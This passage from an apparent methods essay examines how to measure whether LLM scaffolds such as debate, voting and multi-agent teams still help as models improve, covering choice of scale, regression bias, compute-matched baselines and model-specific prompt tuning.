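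Gemini also had very little left to gain on GSM8K. On AIME, a mathematics competition with much harder problems, debate raised the same model's accuracy from 25.0% to 38.3%. It added 13.3 points, or 0.62 in log-odds, and removed 18% of errors. This gain is larger than ChatGPT's debate gain on GSM8K in points and log-odds but smaller as a share of errors.

The best evidence in the paper comes from two models that the researchers ran themselves, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. From the first to the second, the number of questions that both the team and the single agent answered correctly rose, while the number that only the team got right and the number that only the single agent got right each stayed about the same. The gain in points is the difference between those last two numbers, so it must have stayed roughly constant. If the gain was positive, it grew as a share of the single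 agent's errors, because those fell. This comparison gives much less support to the claim that better models erode the advantage of teams.

### Why an interaction can vanish

Many interactions, including a gain that differs between models, depend on the scale of measurement, as Loftus explained in *On interpretation of interactions* (1978). Memory researchers measure how often people answer correctly, but they want to know how much information people have retained. Loftus invented a set of results in which people forgot faster under one condition than another, then drew four possible curves relating the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. Two preserved the difference in forgetting, one removed it and one reversed it.

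*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed was 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it was 60 km/h.

Scaffolds can produce the same kind of disagreement. Suppose a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by 1.5:

| Accuracy without scaffold | Accuracy with scaffold | Points | Errors removed | Change in log-odds |
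|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 4.3 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 20% | 0.41 |
| 90% | 93.1% | 3.1 | 31% | 0.41 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 33% | 0.41 |

If a scaffold multiplies every model's odds of answering correctly by the same factor, its gain in percentage points should rise and then fall as base accuracy improves. The same gain grows as a share of errors and stays constant in log-odds.

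If the results cross, a change of scale can't remove the interaction, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores can't change which of two scores is higher. With two models and one scaffold, results cross if the scaffold helps one model and hurts the other, or if it changes which model scores higher. On GAIA, Planner-Actor-Rater beat planner-then-executor with Claude Haiku 4.5 but lost to it with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Starace tested for an interaction in log-odds, but this crossing would appear in any unit.

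Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, state a related rule that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two experiment is always uninterpretable. In the example with 50%, 60%, 90% and 94%, the strong model averages 37 points more than the weak one, and the scaffold adds 7 points on average. The interaction, half the difference between the two gains, is the smallest effect at only 3 points, so it could disappear on another scale.

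Crossings are rare in practice. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as impossible to remove. They also had 100 students and academics judge invented results, and only four recognised that the interaction was removable.

#### Three models and three scaffolds

A larger experiment can reveal an interaction that no scale removes even if nothing crosses. This example uses Loftus's numbers, with models and scaffolds in place of the original factors:

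| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Scaffold 2 | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Scaffold 1 | 10% | 35% | 55% |

Every model does best with scaffold 3 and worst with scaffold 1, and model C always beats B, which always beats A. Suppose there were a scale on which each score was the sum of a model part (A, B or C) and a scaffold part (S1, S2 or S3), with no interaction. Scaffold 3 with model B beats scaffold 2 with model C, so S3 + B > S2 + C. Scaffold 2 with model A beats scaffold 1 with model B, so S2 + A > S1 + B. Adding these and cancelling S2 and B gives

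S3 + A > S1 + C.

But scaffold 3 with model A scored 50%, while scaffold 1 with model C scored 55%. This violates the condition, so no scale can remove the interaction, and the interaction is real. If scaffold 1 with model C had scored 40%, the condition would have held and a suitable scale might have removed the interaction.

This test, called *double cancellation*, ignores sampling error, and on a small benchmark a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) develops a statistical test for removable interactions.

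### Choosing a scale in advance

The right unit depends on the question. A team deciding whether a scaffold is worth its price should use points, because an extra solved task is worth the same whether the model started at 50% or 90%. Wagenmakers and colleagues do not object to interpreting an interaction in the observed scores. The problem arises when a researcher treats a difference in points as evidence about an underlying ability, such as how well a model can use feedback.

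The share of errors removed suits the question of how many failures a scaffold can repair. In the repair-and-spoil formula from the section on reflection, it equals

a − bp/(1 − p),

where a is the repair rate and b the spoil rate. If the scaffold never spoils a right answer, this is just the repair rate. Otherwise, the penalty for spoiling grows quickly with accuracy, from b at 50% to 9b at 90%.

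Log-odds are a suitable unit for measuring how much capability a scaffold adds. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the log-odds of a right answer are α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. If a scaffold has the same effect as adding δ to the model's capability, the log-odds rise by αδ for weak and strong models alike, so a constant gain in log-odds would mean that the scaffold adds the same amount of capability to every model. This depends on the logistic curve being right, and Wagenmakers and colleagues caution that there may be no single correct scale.

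Researchers should therefore name their main unit before they see the results, and also report the trend in the other two. The conclusion is more robust if the trend has the same direction in all three units. If it doesn't, they should report that the answer depends on the unit.

Another remedy is *matching*, which Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend for comparing groups of people. In a scaffold experiment, the researcher could give the stronger model harder questions, so that both models start at about 50%. If two models have exactly the same baseline, the same one gains more in every unit. The researcher must choose the questions using separate runs, because questions selected for low scores tend to score higher the next time by chance alone. Harder questions may also test different skills.

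### Floors, ceilings and leaked questions

A model that scores 97% can gain at most 3 points. The real ceiling may be lower, since benchmarks can contain wrong answer keys. If 2% of the keys are wrong, a model that reasons perfectly will score about 98%. A scaffold that raises accuracy from 96% to 97% then removes half of the avoidable errors, but the usual formula, which divides the gain by the distance to 100%, gives a quarter.

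Log-odds don't solve this problem. They are infinite at 100%, and near the ceiling they magnify chance differences in scores. On a test with 100 questions, one more right answer changes the log-odds by 0.70 at 98% but by only 0.04 at 50%. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that statistical tests have little power at such extremes, so failing to detect a gain there is weak evidence that the gain is zero.

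A harmful scaffold will look harmless near the floor, because a model that solves 1% of tasks can lose at most one percentage point. On multiple-choice questions with four options, the floor is about 25%, because a model can score that by guessing.

A newer model may also have seen an old benchmark's questions and answers in training, which raises its baseline and leaves fewer questions for the scaffold to improve. GSM8K and HumanEval both date from 2021, so this could have contributed to the small gains that Gao and colleagues measured on Gemini. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and always gets them right, and on the rest it scores p alone and q with the scaffold, its overall gain is (1 − c)(q − p). The leak therefore makes the gain in points look smaller than it is on the questions the model hasn't memorised.

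For example, if the scaffold truly raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and the model has memorised 30% of the questions, its scores will be 65% and 72%. The gain falls from 10 points to 7, and from 0.41 to 0.33 in log-odds. The share of errors removed stays at 20%, because the leak reduces both the gain and the baseline errors by 30%. This holds only if the model answers every leaked question correctly with and without the scaffold.

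Outsiders usually can't tell how much a model has memorised. Yang and Shi found that a Qwen model with only 4 billion parameters scored 94.7% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, higher than any of the four commercial models they tested. They said this was consistent with leaked test questions but had no way to check.

### A slope from chance alone

Chance alone makes a line fitted to gains against baseline accuracy slope downwards when both come from the same runs. For example, if a model's true accuracy is 60% alone and 70% with a scaffold, its gain will look like 16 points if the baseline run happens to score 54%, and like 4 points if it happens to score 66%.

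Yang and Shi derive the size of this effect. Let p now be a model's true baseline accuracy and e the luck in the baseline run, so the measured baseline is p + e. Let the true gain be g + βp, where β is the real trend, and let u be the luck in the scaffold run. The measured gain is the scaffold score minus the baseline score:

gain = g + βp + u − e.

The luck e raises the measured baseline and lowers the measured gain. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the one on the horizontal axis. If p, e and u are independent and the variances of p and e are σp² and σe², the slope tends towards

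(βσp² − σe²) / (σp² + σe²) = λβ − (1 − λ),

where λ = σp²/(σp² + σe²) is the share of the variation in measured baselines that comes from real differences between models.

With λ = 0.8 and no true trend, the slope is −0.2, so a model that scores 10 points higher without the scaffold seems to gain 2 points less from it. If the gain truly grows with β = 0.25, the slope is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 = 0, and the regression shows no trend.

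A λ of 0.8 is realistic for a small benchmark. Suppose the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 14 points. A single run of 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points near 50% accuracy, which gives λ = 0.8. With 20 tasks, as in Kim and colleagues' check of the 45% rule, λ would be about 0.61 and the false slope −0.39. With 500 tasks, the false slope would be only about −0.02.

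These figures assume that the luck in the two runs is independent. If the baseline and the scaffold run on the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, which cancels part of the bias. Changing the unit doesn't remove the bias, because luck in the baseline run affects the gain in all three units.

The bias pushes slopes downward, so it could have contributed to findings that gains shrink. It can't explain the rising slopes that Ariel and colleagues found for chain-of-thought on MATH-500.

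### Measuring capability on other tasks

The remedy is to take the capability on the horizontal axis from runs that play no part in the gain. If this measure is p + e′, where the luck e′ has variance σe′² and is independent of everything else, the slope becomes

βσp² / (σp² + σe′²) = λ′β,

where λ′ = σp²/(σp² + σe′²). A true slope of zero now stays at zero, because the negative term has gone. A real trend looks weaker than it is, however. With β = −0.3 and λ′ = 0.8, the line would have a slope of −0.24. Independent measurement can therefore hide a trend but can't create one.

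Yang and Shi checked this with 400 simulated experiments for each of several settings. They counted how often the 95% interval for the slope lay entirely below zero, which should happen about 2.5% of the time if there is no trend. The last column gives the same count when the true slope was −0.2:

| Source of the capability measure | False trend found | True slope of −0.2 found |
|---|---|---|
| Same runs as the gain | 19–20% | 99–100% |
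| Different runs of the same tasks | 7% | 80–87% |
| Tasks from other domains | 7–10% | 74–93% |

Using the same runs produces a false shrinking trend about one time in five. It also seems to detect real trends best, but only because the bias adds to them. The other methods produce fewer false trends, but still about three or four times as many as they should. The highest detection rate with other domains, 93%, required five runs per task instead of three.

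The simulations included only random variation at the level of individual tasks. In Yang and Shi's experiment, results varied around the fitted line 18.6 times as much as this variation alone would produce, because some models suited some domains much better than others. A researcher who plans a study from such simulations alone will test too few models or domains to detect the trend. In Yang and Shi's data, the biased method gave a slope of −0.55 instead of −0.41, though the difference could also be due to chance.

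## Matching compute between scaffold and baseline

Even when capability is measured on separate tasks, the baseline's budget can create false trends. Five agents that debate for two rounds make ten model calls. If the baseline is a single answer, the measured gain combines whatever the agents learned from one another with the effect of running the model ten times. A *compute-matched baseline* avoids this problem because it is allowed as many tokens, samples or dollars as the scaffold uses.

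### How extra samples imitate a trend

Suppose a scaffold makes five calls per question, and the messages between the calls add nothing, so it does as well as a vote over five samples. If no two wrong answers agree, the earlier voting calculation applies, and the scaffold's gain over a single sample is 34 points for a model that is right 50% of the time, 27 points for one at 70%, and 10 points for one at 90%. An evaluator who used the single sample as the baseline would conclude that the scaffold loses its value as models improve, but its gain over a five-sample vote is zero for all three models.

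The scaffold's gain can also falsely appear to grow as base models improve. If every question has only one possible wrong answer, the same scaffold adds nothing to a model with 50% accuracy and 14 percentage points to one with 70%.

### Splitting a gain into compute and coordination

In November 2026 Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposed a procedure for such comparisons, called Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation (PACE). It is meant for teams of agents, but most of it applies to any scaffold that makes several calls. The evaluator records six kinds of resource for both the scaffold and the baseline:

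- thinking tokens, which the model writes as reasoning before it answers
- all tokens, both read and written, across every call
- money
- time, either added up over the calls or as the user experiences it
- the number of independent samples
- calls to outside tools and checkers, such as unit tests

No experiment can hold all six equal at once, so the evaluator has to declare, before seeing any results, which ones the comparison will match. The evaluator then has to report the others or mark them as unmeasured.

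Let S be the scaffold's accuracy and A the accuracy of a single answer. Let f be the best accuracy the same model could reach on the scaffold's budget if none of its calls could read another's output, whether by voting, by reasoning for longer or by a mixture of the two. Then

S − A = (S − f) + (f − A).

The term S − f is the *coordination effect*, and f − A is the *compute effect*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applies this split to 14 model-benchmark pairs from an experiment by Choi and colleagues. A single answer averaged 67.0%, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote over five samples 74.7%. Debate's gain of 4.5 points over the single answer is therefore 7.6 points from compute and −3.1 from coordination. The vote is only one way to spend the budget, so the true f may be higher and the coordination effect worse than −3.1.

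### Which baselines can settle the question

Exact matching is often impossible, but PACE needs only the direction of the mismatch:

| Baseline's use of the declared resources | Scaffold scores higher | Scaffold scores the same or lower |
|---|---|---|
| No more than the scaffold | Undecided | Coordination gave no gain |
| At least as much as the scaffold | Scaffold beats this baseline | Undecided |

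If a baseline matches the scaffold while using less compute, it would do at least as well with the same amount. If the scaffold beats a baseline that uses less compute, the extra compute might explain the lead. When both use the same amount, either result is informative. But even when the scaffold wins at equal compute, it has beaten only one particular baseline, and another way of using that compute might have scored higher.

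An evaluator can test the top row on debate without making any new calls, by taking a vote over the answers the agents gave before reading one another's. Choi and colleagues' five-sample vote was of this kind, and on average it beat the finished debate despite using fewer tokens and no more of any other resource.

### Why ten calls can use as many tokens as 26 samples

An evaluator can credit a debate with a gain only if it beats a vote over independent samples that uses at least as many tokens. Matching ten debate calls with ten samples undercounts the debate's tokens, because the agents also read each other's answers.

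Suppose the prompt is 100 tokens and each reply is 400, so one sample uses 500 tokens and the reply's share is r = 0.8. In round one, five agents use 5 × 500 = 2,500 tokens. In round two, each agent also reads the other four replies, which adds 1,600 tokens per agent, so the round uses 5 × 2,100 = 10,500. The total is 13,000 tokens, enough for 26 single samples.

For K agents and T rounds, where each agent reads only the previous round's messages, the equivalent number of samples is

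KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

With K = 5, T = 2 and r = 0.8, the total is 10 + 16 = 26, and a third round would raise it to 47. If the prompt were 1,600 tokens long, r would be 0.2 and the two-round total would be only 14.

The right number of baseline samples also depends on the model. The formula assumes that agents send their whole replies, but a model with built-in reasoning usually sends only its visible answer. Suppose such a model writes 4,000 hidden tokens before each 400-token answer. One sample then uses 4,500 tokens and the same debate uses 53,000, or about 12 samples' worth. A ten-sample baseline for every model would be far too small for the older model and nearly right for the newer one, which alone could make the gain from debate seem to shrink.

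### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then re-read the published tables of nine studies, covering 516 team configurations. Five of the studies compared their teams with both a single greedy answer and a vote over sampled answers, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the greedy answer in 123 of these pairs, but in 53 of those 123 it tied with or lost to the vote.

Only 15 of these 53 leads were large enough to distinguish from chance under the audit's main assumption about how closely the two systems' answers agree, so many might have disappeared in a rerun anyway. The other 70 leads persisted against the vote, but where the vote used fewer tokens than the team, the extra tokens might still explain the lead.

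Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or resource-matched baselines, and they scored lower on average in all eight studies that used such baselines. They trailed by 5.3 points with ordinary instruction-tuned models and by 2.8 points with reasoning models, the more recent kind.

The nine studies are not a representative sample. Six set out to check other researchers' claims, and one supplies 180 of the 516 configurations, so the averages can't show how often teams help in general. In the ninth study, by Wunderlich and colleagues, teams came out 2.0 points ahead. That study compared systems at roughly similar compute but didn't match compute on each question.

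### Equal budgets for thinking

One study in the audit, *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), directly controls one resource, thinking tokens. Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit, which ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens per question, and each team had to divide its allowance among its members. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require linking several facts. The models were Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

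These are averages over all four models and both benchmarks, for the single agent, the sequential team (whose members each do one step of a plan) and debate, which was the most consistently strong team:

| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

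Tran and Kiela dismiss the top row because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning. The limit also failed to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% and the single agent 36.8%, but the team's reported usage was 281 thinking tokens, compared with 84 for the single agent. Google's documentation gives 128 as the smallest thinking budget for this model, so a team making several calls could hardly stay under 100 in total.

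#### Limits on thinking and actual use

Each budget was an upper limit, and the single agent usually stopped well short of it. These are the results on MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000, with average thinking tokens per question:

| Model | Single agent | Tokens used | Debate | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27.1% | 1,462 | 24.4% | 4,465 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.7% | 724 | 36.0% | 2,506 |
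| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 1,687 | 35.4% | 4,390 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 1,522 | 45.8% | 6,615 |

For the two open-weight models, the single agent won with about a third of the tokens, so coordination gave no gain on this resource. Debate was ahead with both Gemini models. Its 3-point lead with Pro is an exception to Tran and Kiela's summary that single agents match or beat teams at every useful budget. But debate used over four times as many tokens there, so by the PACE rule this lead is undecided. (Some of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight.)

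Lengthening the single agent's prompt with an instruction to consider several interpretations of the question first raised Pro's score on MuSiQue from 41.9% to 45.5% with a limit of 5,000, compared with 47.0% for debate. Part of debate's lead therefore came from the single agent leaving some of its budget unused.

#### Why reported token counts are hard to trust

Tran and Kiela allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 thinking tokens. The single agent's reported usage averaged 1,687 tokens, but the returned reasoning text was only about 251 words, or some 359 tokens. Tran and Kiela concluded that the reported counts were heavily inflated.

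Google's documentation suggests another explanation. Users see only a summary of the reasoning, while the limits and charges apply to the full text. The reported count could therefore be correct and the length of the visible text misleading. Outsiders can't check either explanation because they never see the full text.

The controls are also imprecise. Google warns that a model may overshoot or undershoot its token budget, and for Gemini 3 models it recommends settings such as "low" and "high" instead of a token budget. *Batch Prediction*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, reports that one Gemini 3.1 model's batch results omitted the thinking-token count. Researchers can request equal settings, but they often can't verify that two systems did equal amounts of thinking.

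#### Five Gemini models

Tran and Kiela also removed the limit and compared the single agent with the sequential team on MuSiQue across five Gemini models. The single agent's accuracy ranged from 25.8% with Gemini 2 Flash-Lite to 49.1% with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The team trailed with every model, by 3.9 points with Gemini 2 Flash and by 0.2 or 0.3 with the other four. The team's effect on accuracy shows no sign of changing with capability. However, the experiment did not include debate, which did better than the sequential team on the Gemini models in the main MuSiQue tests.

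The researchers could make the sequential team win by damaging the reasoning text before the model gave its answer. When they replaced 30% of the tokens in Qwen's reasoning at random, the single agent scored 24.3% and the team scored 21.7%. When they replaced 70%, the team scored 22.5% and the single agent scored 20.0%. This fits the earlier argument that teams help when a single agent uses its context poorly.

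### Small models debating against a vote

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested debate on 23 open-weight models, most of them with 35 billion parameters or fewer. They chose small models because large ones leave little to improve on common benchmarks. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, which makes nine replies, and the baseline was a vote over nine independent samples. These are averages over the 23 models, with 100 questions per task:

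| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat the single answer by 3 to 7 points on every task except arithmetic, where there was little room to improve. The vote produced nearly the same gains, and on CommonsenseQA it beat debate by 2.3 points. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the agents read one another's replies. The voting baseline did at least as well as debate, within chance, without using more of any of these resources, which is evidence against a gain from coordination.

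Ferreira and colleagues had 80 teams of three different models debate, and compared each team with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Debate scored 1.0 points lower on average. Mixed teams of weak models sometimes beat their best member by 10 points or more, but they did so more often by voting than by debating.

#### An error that looked like a result

Debate initially scored 1.8 points below the vote. The transcripts were so long that some models had no room left to reply, and the scoring program counted their empty replies as wrong. When the researchers reran the affected cases with a larger context window, the gap was 0.06 points.

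The error affected only five models, all of which write long reasoning. If many of a study's newer models were of this kind, its results could wrongly suggest that debate stops working because models improve, rather than because of the window size. The opposite error occurred on the hardest questions, where debate briefly seemed to beat the vote because a limit on reply length cut off the baseline's answers.

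#### Messages from the wrong question

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a similar test with Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single greedy answer scored 40.8%, five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7%, and a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with about 30% fewer tokens than the debate. Debate scored 15.9 points higher than the single answer but 1.5 points lower than the vote (95% interval for debate minus vote: −6.5 to 3.5).

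In another condition, each agent read messages about a different question, cut or repeated to match the length of the real ones. Debate with these messages still scored 55.0%, so the messages' content accounted for at most a small part of the gain. In real debate, all five agents ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

### When reading uses up the room for thinking

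Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, offer a theory of why debate can do worse than voting. Each agent has a window of W tokens that must hold everything it reads and writes. If the question takes q tokens, fixed overhead c and each message m, an agent in a debate of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for reasoning. A voter reads no messages, so it keeps W − q − c. The model's accuracy depends on this room. Nguyen and colleagues fit a curve in which accuracy is P·φ(g), where P is what the model would reach with unlimited room and

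φ(g) = g^κ / (g^κ + h^κ).

Here h is the room at which the model reaches half of P, and κ sets how steeply accuracy rises around that point.

Take a window of 2,000 tokens, with 200 for the question and overhead and 300 for each message. A voter has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, but an agent in a debate of five has only 600. If P is 80%, h is 400 and κ is 2, the voter is right 76% of the time and the debater 55%, before the debaters revise their answers. Debate can make up the difference only if reading the messages raises P. If that increase is ΔP, the condition for debate to win is

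ΔP·φ(600) > P·(φ(1,800) − φ(600)).

This requires an increase of 30 points, which would take P past 100%, so debate can't win. With an 8,000-token window, the same calculation gives a required increase of less than 0.1 points.

The experiments fit this account. Nguyen and colleagues compared debate with voting in 980 settings, using five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, four benchmarks, and various windows and group sizes. Voting did at least as well as debate in 93% of settings and significantly better in 57%, while debate did significantly better in 0.5%. Voting led by an average of 42 points in the smallest window (1,200 tokens), but by less than 1 point in windows of 6,000 tokens or more.

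When measured directly, reading other agents' messages slightly raised a model's accuracy in some cases and slightly lowered it in others. With more room in the context window, debate no longer does worse than the baseline, but it does not clearly do better. Newer models usually have much larger windows, so lack of room should matter less. However, a model that reasons at great length may still run out of room in a window that would be ample for an older model.

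### What to hold equal

The size of the matched baseline depends on which resource the evaluator chooses. The earlier debate, with its 100-token prompt and 400-token replies, used 4,000 output tokens and 9,000 input tokens. That equals 10 samples by output tokens, 26 by total tokens, and about 14 by price if an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Matching on time doesn't limit the number of samples, because they can run in parallel, and a vote of any size would finish in about half the time of a two-round debate.

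| Held equal | Question it answers | Problem when models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens | Is the scaffold better than letting the model reason for longer? | Ignores reading, and some developers hide the count |
| All tokens | Is the scaffold better than processing the same amount of text in another way? | Treats cheap and expensive tokens alike |
| Dollars | Which system should a buyer choose? | Prices change and include the seller's profit |
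| Time | Which system gives the best answer by a deadline? | Depends on parallel calls and busy servers |

To test whether a scaffold's gain persists as models improve, the evaluator should match compute within each model, giving the baseline as much as the scaffold used with that model, because a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. A loop that stops once an answer passes a check will also make fewer calls with a strong model, so that model's baseline should get fewer calls too. Yang and Shi similarly set a separate token limit for each model and domain.

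Reasoning effort is part of the compute budget. In Rodionov's experiment, raising GPT-5.6-sol from the xhigh to the max setting improved the general agent by 18.8 points, nearly as much as the specialised agent's 21.4-point lead at xhigh. Comparing the two agents only at xhigh would have overlooked a higher setting as the simplest alternative to the scaffold.

A weak model in a scaffold can be compared with a strong model alone only if the budget is measured in money or time. If a small model costs 1 cent per answer and a large one costs 10 cents, a scaffold that makes ten calls to the small model costs about as much as one call to the large model, so the large model is the relevant baseline for a buyer. This comparison doesn't measure how the scaffold's gain changes with model capability.

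Comparing at a single budget may also be misleading, as the reversal between 100 and 1,000 thinking tokens shows. Plotting results over a range of budgets, as Wang, Jain and colleagues do for voting and debate, avoids this problem.

### When a scaffold is still worth its price

Debate did raise Llama-3.1-8B's score from 40.8% to 56.7%, and someone with only those two options would choose debate. Matching compute matters because it adds a third option, the vote, which in this case scored higher than debate and used less compute.

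A program can't put essays or large code changes to a vote, so for these Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests comparing the scaffold with one extra model call that reads all the samples and writes a final answer. Yang, Qu and colleagues found that adding identical voters stops helping after a few samples, so a larger budget may not improve a vote but could still help a scaffold that adds something new.

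A scaffold may add a tool, a checker or a different model. The expert-designed team that raised GPT-5 from 57.0% to 96.5% had tools that its baseline lacked, according to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. That makes the result weaker evidence that the gain from coordination grows with capability, though the tools may well have been worth adding. To measure what the team structure adds, the evaluator has to give the single agent the same tools.

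Private information is another candidate, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-option question among five Llama agents so that each agent's share pointed to the wrong answer. Debate reached 18.2% accuracy, compared with 1.0% for a vote using a similar number of tokens and 25% expected from guessing. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5% using 777 tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the debate.

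When a scaffold adds accuracy that nothing cheaper provides, the buyer can compare the price of each extra solved task with its value. Suppose the scaffold adds 50 cents to the price of a task. If it raises accuracy by 20 points, each extra solved task costs $2.50. If a better model reduces the gain to 2 points, each one costs $25, and a company that values a solved task at $10 would do better to drop the scaffold. The scaffold would still be worth keeping if calls to the new model cost a fifth as much, because each extra solved task would then cost $5.

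## Scaffolds tuned to one model

A comparison with matched compute is still unfair if the scaffold was tuned on one of the models. Developers usually build a scaffold by running it with a particular model, reading the failures and revising the scaffold in response. The result suits that model and may do worse with another, whether weaker or stronger.

### How a scaffold comes to fit a model

Scaffolds most often become tuned to one model through their prompts. A developer adds a rule for each mistake the model keeps making, and another model that doesn't make those mistakes may gain nothing from the rules or misapply them. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts that an optimiser had written for one model on other models. Scores rose in 31 of 49 pairings and fell in 16. The prompt written for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain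 on its own model but lowered scores on five of the seven others.

Such losses need not come from a difference in capability. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), some prompts that had improved one model's text classification made Qwen3-235B, a model of comparable ability, significantly worse at it. Gains due only to luck should have shrunk towards zero on the new model, so a significant loss suggests that the prompts fitted the first model's errors.

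Scaffolds can also fit a model through the *answer parser*, the code that extracts the final answer from a reply. Khan's parser for GSM8K first looks for a number after the words "Final Answer:", which only one of the tested prompts asks for, and then for a boxed answer. If it finds neither, it takes the last number in the reply, so a correct answer that ends with "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" is read as 40 and counted as wrong. A newer model could lose points this way just because it formats its answers differently.

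Tool formats cause similar problems. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote tool definitions, for example by merging or splitting tools, while keeping the tasks and possible actions the same. Agents often performed differently with the new definitions.

Training can strengthen this dependence. *DCAS* (2026) tested four fine-tuned coding models of 30 to 32 billion parameters in four harnesses. Each did worse in at least one harness it had not trained on, and scores varied more between harnesses than they had before fine-tuning. Two models at first failed completely in Claude Code because their context length conflicted with a limit written into the harness. Like the software defect in the GAIA study, these failures came from an incompatibility and don't measure how well the models can program.

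### Frozen gains and retuned gains

Developers who keep one scaffold s unchanged and move it from model to model see its *frozen gain*, the G(m, s) defined at the start. If they instead look for the best scaffold for each model, with the same effort every time, they see the *retuned gain*,

R(m) = max G(m, s),

where the maximum is over the scaffolds s that they tried for model m.

These invented gains, in points, show how the answers can differ:

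| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold tuned on the older model | 12 | 3 |
| Scaffold tuned on the newer model | 4 | 11 |

From the older model to the newer one, the gain shrinks for the scaffold tuned on the older model and grows for the one tuned on the newer model. When the scaffold is retuned for each model, the gain barely changes, from 12 to 11. Researchers who run a well-known 2023 scaffold on current models are measuring the top row, so they will tend to find that gains shrink.

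A team that plans to upgrade its model without changing its scaffold needs to know the frozen gain. The retuned gain matters more for whether scaffold engineering will remain worthwhile, but it is harder to measure because developers have to retune the scaffold for every model and improve the baseline prompt with equal care.

*Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre et al., 2026) came close to this by automating the tuning. Its program builds a harness for repairing software security flaws. In each round, the target model attempts each of 24 training tasks twice, then Claude Opus 5.5 reads the logs and proposes two sets of changes. The program keeps a change only if it helps on 40 separate tasks and again on fresh runs of those tasks. Each build lasted at most 12 rounds.

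The program built harnesses for Gemma-4-31B, the smaller Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-120B. On three benchmarks not used for tuning, the gains ranged from 10.6 to 36.1 points. Gemma-4-31B gained 32.2 points from its own harness and 24.5 from one built for another model, so about three quarters of the gain did not depend on tuning the harness to that model. GPT-OSS-120B gained from its own harness but lost 12.2 points with another model's, so someone who tested only the other model's harness might have concluded that harnesses hurt GPT-OSS-120B.

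### The Prompting Inversion

Khan's paper contains a widely quotable example of a scaffold that stops working. The "Sculpting" prompt tells the model that it is a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", that it must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, and that it must not use outside common sense. Khan compared it with the bare question and with ordinary chain-of-thought on GSM8K:

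| Model | Questions | Bare question | Chain-of-thought | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

Khan calls this the "Prompting Inversion" and argues that rules that prevented errors in GPT-4o became too restrictive for GPT-5. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With chain-of-thought, GPT-5 took this to mean twice as old. With the rules, it took the phrase literally and calculated that Ben's phone was three years old.

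The evidence that the rules helped GPT-4o is weak. The difference between 97 and 93 is four questions. Even in the best case, where the rules corrected four answers and spoiled none, the exact two-sided p-value is the probability that four fair coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

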